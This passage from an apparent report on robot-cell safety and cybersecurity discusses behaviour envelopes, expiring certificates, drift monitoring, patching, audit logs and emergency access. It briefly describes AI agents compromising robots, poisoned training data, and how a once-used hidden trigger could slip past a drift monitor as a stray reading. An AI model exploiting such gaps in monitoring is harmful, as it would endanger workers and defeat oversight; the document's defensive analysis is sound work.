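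A standard would need to turn this into a test, and the following version is an inference. During acceptance, the integrator replaces the task program with one that commands the worst movements the arm can make, such as reaching face height, exceeding the speed limit, turning the sharp corner of the bracket towards a dummy, and opening the gripper above the dummy. The cell passes if the safety controller prevents all of these. An ordinary acceptance test would only show that the approved program runs safely.

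The test has a cost for small integrators, but it also saves them work. If the robot stays within the envelope whatever command it receives, they don't have to analyse each way of corrupting the task controller separately. The dispute over new hazards also matters less, because integrators no longer have to predict which of 40,000 sequences an attacker would choose.

A tight envelope, however, removes much of what makes a general-purpose robot attractive. An arm that may handle only one part at waist height is safer than one that can tidy the whole bench, but a written program could do the same job. A rule such as "never pick up a knife" is harder to enforce, because the monitor would have to recognise knives, which would probably require another learned component. Owners who want the wider range of tasks may have to keep people farther away while the robot performs them.

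### Safety claims that expire

EN 50742 would give each safety function a security level (SRSL) alongside its performance level. A further step would make the safety claim depend on the security level. The cell's documents might replace "PL d" with "PL d, provided SRSL 2 protection is in place, remote access is off, and the threat analysis is no more than two years old", although no published source proposes this wording.

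The conditions matter because the assumptions behind the security level can change. Connecting the cell to the internet increases its exposure and gives an attacker a longer window of opportunity. Attackers can also become more capable even if the cell stays the same.

According to IBF Solutions, machines often stay in use for 20 years or more. A cell sold in early 2027 could still be running in 2047. If the manufacturer supports the cell's software for five years, the normal minimum under the Cyber Resilience Act, the owner may have no security updates for the remaining 15.

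*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that a certificate issued at the time of sale can't remain valid through such changes. A product that passed every check can become easy to attack without changing, because attackers have better tools for finding its flaws. The paper cites an analysis of 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits, in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about five in 2023 and zero in 2025. Over the same period, the share of exploits that existed on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

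The fall is probably real but less steep than it looks. The analysis covers only flaws that have been exploited, and an exploit that takes two years to appear can't yet be in the figures for 2025. The analysis also covers software in general, not robot controllers.

AI may also reduce the money and skill that attackers need. At an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, plus 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In March 2026, according to Mayoral-Vilches, an open-source AI agent compromised three consumer robots, using attacks that had once required deep expertise. An attacker whom a manufacturer rated as moderately capable in 2027 may need much less skill by 2030 to do the same damage.

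Mayoral-Vilches, who works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, proposes continuous defence by AI agents. He reports that a defensive agent contained attacks on a humanoid and a robotic lawn mower, and that the same attacks fully compromised the machines when they were undefended. In a cobot cell, such an agent could reasonably guard the network, but it should not be able to change safety settings, because that would make a learned component part of every safety function that uses them.

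A small factory might ignore an expiry date, or pay a consultant every two years to sign the same form. Tying the review to particular events, with a date only as a fallback, would make it less of a formality.

### Reopening the assurance case when something changes

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a system for deciding when a robot's approval no longer holds. They define a certified region B, which contains the states and conditions that the approval covered. The system then measures how far the robot's present state S(t) is from that region:

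Δ(t) = the shortest distance from S(t) to any point in B

Δ is zero while the robot stays inside the region. If the bracket cell's approval covered lighting from 400 to 800 lux, a reading of 500 lux would give a distance of zero, and a reading of 300 lux would give a distance of 100 lux. In practice Δ is a set of such measurements, which Eide and Holt group under the model itself, its abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings.

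The proposed response depends on what has drifted. If the model or its performance drifts too far, the system automatically restricts what the robot may do, and only a human review can lift the restrictions. If the surroundings drift, the old test results no longer describe the place where the robot works, so the owner has to recertify the robot or redefine its permitted conditions. This makes sense in principle, but during that review the cell could keep running at full speed in lighting where nobody has tested the person detector. It would be safer to slow the arm before the review begins.

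The permission also depends on the robot's worst confirmed behaviour, not its average. A single bad reading doesn't count until a second one, or an investigation, confirms it. Without that rule, stray readings would eventually leave any robot severely restricted. If a robot were tested daily and one test in 1,000 gave a falsely bad result, there would be an 84% chance of at least one such result within five years. But the rule also helps an attacker who uses a hidden trigger only once, because the bad result would look like a stray reading unless somebody investigated it.

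Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have no trial results or tested thresholds. They also leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws a robot's permission is itself a safety function that needs a PL or SIL rating. If people depend on it to prevent injury, it seems clear that it is. A standard could not adopt the scheme as it stands, but it could adopt a list of events that reopen the assurance case. This table adapts that list to a cobot cell.

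| Event | Evidence that may no longer hold | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a learned model | Test results for the old weights | Repeat the tests, with the laser scanner in place |
| Patch to the task controller | Proof that the safety controller is unaffected | Test the safety functions and the link between the two controllers |
| New advisory or attack tool | The rating of the attacker's capability | Isolate the cell and redo the threat analysis |
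| New lighting, layout or workpiece | The conditions of the original tests | Slow the arm and retest |
| Safety setting changed by an unknown person | Every claim that uses the setting | Stop, restore the signed copy and investigate |

Machinery standards are already moving in this direction. IBF Solutions reports that the 2026 draft of ISO 13849-2 extends validation from testing alone to principles that apply throughout a machine's life, though its contents are not final.

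### Patching against recertification

Security engineers want to install a patch immediately, while safety engineers want evidence that the patched machine still works. If a supplier issued a patch every month and each one needed two weeks of retesting, the cell would run with a known flaw for 24 weeks a year. Skipping the tests would remove that delay, but a faulty patch could slow the sensor data or reset a limit.

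Gleirscher and colleagues say that people rarely consider the safety implications of patches. They add that a supplier may deliver a patch only as an executable file, so the integrator can't see what it changes. Sometimes no patch exists yet, and few factories are equipped to decide quickly whether to keep running.

Separating the task controller from the safety controller would ease the conflict. If a patch affects only the task controller and the behaviour envelope holds for any command, a short test of the safety functions may be enough. A patch to the safety controller needs the full procedure. In the meantime, the owner can disconnect remote access or switch off the vulnerable service, as Universal Robots recommended for PolyScope 5.

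Approving changes in advance could also help. Eide and Holt point to the change plans that the FDA, the US medical regulator, accepts for devices that use AI. In these plans, the manufacturer sets out future changes, and the limits they must stay within, before making any of them. An integrator could agree a similar plan with its customer or notified body. The plan wouldn't cover an emergency patch of an unexpected kind, so someone would still have to decide whether installing the patch or delaying it was more dangerous.

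### Logs that distinguish a fault from an attack

To tell a worn sensor from a falsified reading, an investigator needs sensor readings, stored images and login records, as well as the record of changes that the Machinery Regulation requires. Gleirscher and colleagues call for one audit policy that serves both security investigations and accident reconstruction.

The volume of logged data is a problem. Eide and Holt estimate that one reading a second produces about 150 million entries in five years. A policy that issues a command every 10 milliseconds would produce 100 times as many. Images take up far more space. A camera that records ten 100-kilobyte images a second for 4,000 hours a year would fill about 14 terabytes annually. A cell could keep full images for the last hour and permanently save only those taken around stops, alarms and changes of settings, but an attack that triggered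 none of these events would leave no permanent images.

Gleirscher and colleagues warn that logging may also slow critical services or even lock them up. The logger should therefore receive a copy of the data and have no way to delay the safety controller. Eide and Holt suggest that each entry include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. An unbroken chain shows that nobody has altered the log, but the original readings could still be false.

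Gleirscher and colleagues suggest that the monitoring factories already use to predict wear could also reveal malware. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, made the machines wear out faster. If maintenance records show that a robot arm suddenly needs new gearboxes twice as often, engineers have reason to check its control settings as well as its lubrication.

### Access control in an emergency

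A password meant to keep intruders out can also stop a colleague from freeing someone's trapped hand. Gleirscher and colleagues call such cases "deadly conflicts" and give the example of an access rule that blocks data essential for safety.

One way to resolve the conflict is to let anyone at the cell take actions that reduce the danger, but require a login for actions that could increase it. Pressing the emergency stop or backing the arm away from a hand would need no login, whereas restarting the robot or raising a speed limit would. The rule needs care because some actions can reduce one danger and create another. Opening the gripper, for example, frees a trapped finger but may drop a casting on someone's foot. The controls that need no login should also be physical ones at the cell, because an attacker could easily cause false stops if anyone could send a stop command over the network.

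Continuous authentication makes the problem harder. The researchers were studying systems that recognise a worker from the forces applied to the robot, hand movements, eye movements or heartbeat. These could detect when an untrained person has taken over from a trained one. But a worker in pain or panic may push harder and have a faster pulse than usual, so the system could lock out the authorised person at the worst moment. Electrical noise from arc welding, which one of the project's industrial partners used cobots for, could also disrupt wireless authentication. If the system loses track of who is present, it should slow the arm and refuse new programs, but leave the stop and release controls working.

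### Who has to act

EU law places most of the responsibility on the manufacturer, as Sylvie Mbayin of Danfoss stressed in Industrial Vehicle Technology International. But the manufacturer may not know when the owner moves a lamp, opens a firewall port or gives a contractor the password, and the owner may not know that the model's supplier has found poisoned training data. Eide and Holt don't settle whether a robot's provider or its user should manage its permission to operate.

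Synchronisation points could work between companies as well as between teams. The contract for the bracket cell might name who reads security advisories, who may disconnect the cell without asking, and who pays for retesting after a patch. It should also cover what happens if the integrator goes out of business. If the integrator closes in the eighth year of the cell's 20-year life and held the only key for signing safety settings, the owner can no longer make a legitimate change to those settings without replacing their protection. Keeping a copy of the key and the test records with a third party would avoid this.
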